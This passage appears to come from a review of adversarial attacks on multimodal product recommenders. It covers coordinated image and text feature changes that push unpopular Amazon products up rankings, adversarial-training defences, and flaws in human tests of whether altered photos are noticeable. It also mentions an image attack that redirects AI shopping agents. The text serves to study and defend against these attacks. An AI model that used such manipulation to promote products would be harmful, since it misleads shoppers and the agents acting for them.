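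The researchers attacked 100 unpopular products in each of three Amazon datasets, and the products' hit rate in the top 50 rose. They also found that the users who most influenced the change to the image features were mostly different from those who most influenced the change to the text features. The two changes could therefore pull a product towards different groups of customers and partly cancel out. Guan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since coordinating the image and the text raised the share of top 20 lists from 56% to 72%.

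The defence treats every product as a possible target instead of training against that formula, because nobody knows in advance which product an attacker will promote. It looks for changes to the image and text features that increase the recommender's own ranking error. An extra term favours changes that shift both in the same direction, so that the recommender trains against stronger attacks. Xian and colleagues report that this made recommenders much more resistant while keeping their accuracy acceptable.

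Changing features directly is a reasonable choice for a defence. It is much faster than altering photos, and a recommender that resists every feature change up to a certain limit also resists any photo that changes the features by no more than that. But the researchers would need to measure how much real altered photos change the features to know whether the limit is high enough. AMR's limit was apparently too low for Anelli and colleagues' altered photos.

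The feature limit is no evidence for claims about what people see. The problem is even clearer with text, because a description consists of whole words. There may be no other sentence whose features are very close to the original's, and if there is one, readers may still notice the new wording.

Studies that alter actual images, such as the attack on AI agents in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, avoid this problem because other researchers could show the images to viewers. If an agent chooses the product, a shopper may see the photo only briefly or not at all, so the viewers in such a test should mainly represent moderators.

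### A better test with viewers

Ling and colleagues showed their images to people in a test they say was modeled partly on the SPAF paper. They gave 100 volunteers 50 pairs of images, each with an original photo and its altered version, and asked them to pick the original. Half the pairs came from Amazon and half from Tradesy. After five practice trials, the volunteers saw each pair for five seconds.

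This forced-choice test checks whether an altered photo looks the same as its original far more directly than LPIPS, SSIM or FID can. Its 5,000 answers are also enough to distinguish 55% correct from 50%, which takes about 2,100 answers with 50 per person and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers. None of the noise-based attacks on recommenders discussed earlier was evaluated with a similar test.

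Ling and colleagues conclude that AUV-Fusion is harder to notice than the other attacks, but they published the scores only as a chart, without exact percentages or confidence intervals. They calculated how often people chose each image and treat a value near 0.5 as a sign that people couldn't tell the altered image from the original. This works for a single pair but not for an average over pairs. If people picked the original 80% of the time for half the photos and 20% for the other half, the average would be 50%, even though they could see a difference in every pair.

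An image generator may smooth away grain and compression damage when it redraws a photo, and viewers may then mistake the cleaner picture for the original. A score well below 50% is therefore evidence of a visible change, as is a score well above 50%. Measuring how far each photo's score is from 50%, in either direction, would catch both cases.

The viewer test and the ranking test also may not have used the same images. The ranking test used at most ten products per dataset, but the viewers saw 25 pairs from each, so some pairs must have shown either other products or several versions of the same photo. The attack's effect can vary from photo to photo, so the images that people failed to spot may not be the ones that rose in the rankings.

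Apart from this test, the newer evidence on visibility is mostly weaker than the older evidence. Anelli and colleagues used LPIPS scores to compare each photo with its own original, and pixel budgets to limit the change in the finished image. Chen and colleagues replaced both with a score for whole collections of images. Guan and colleagues and Xian and colleagues set limits on changes to numbers that shoppers never see.
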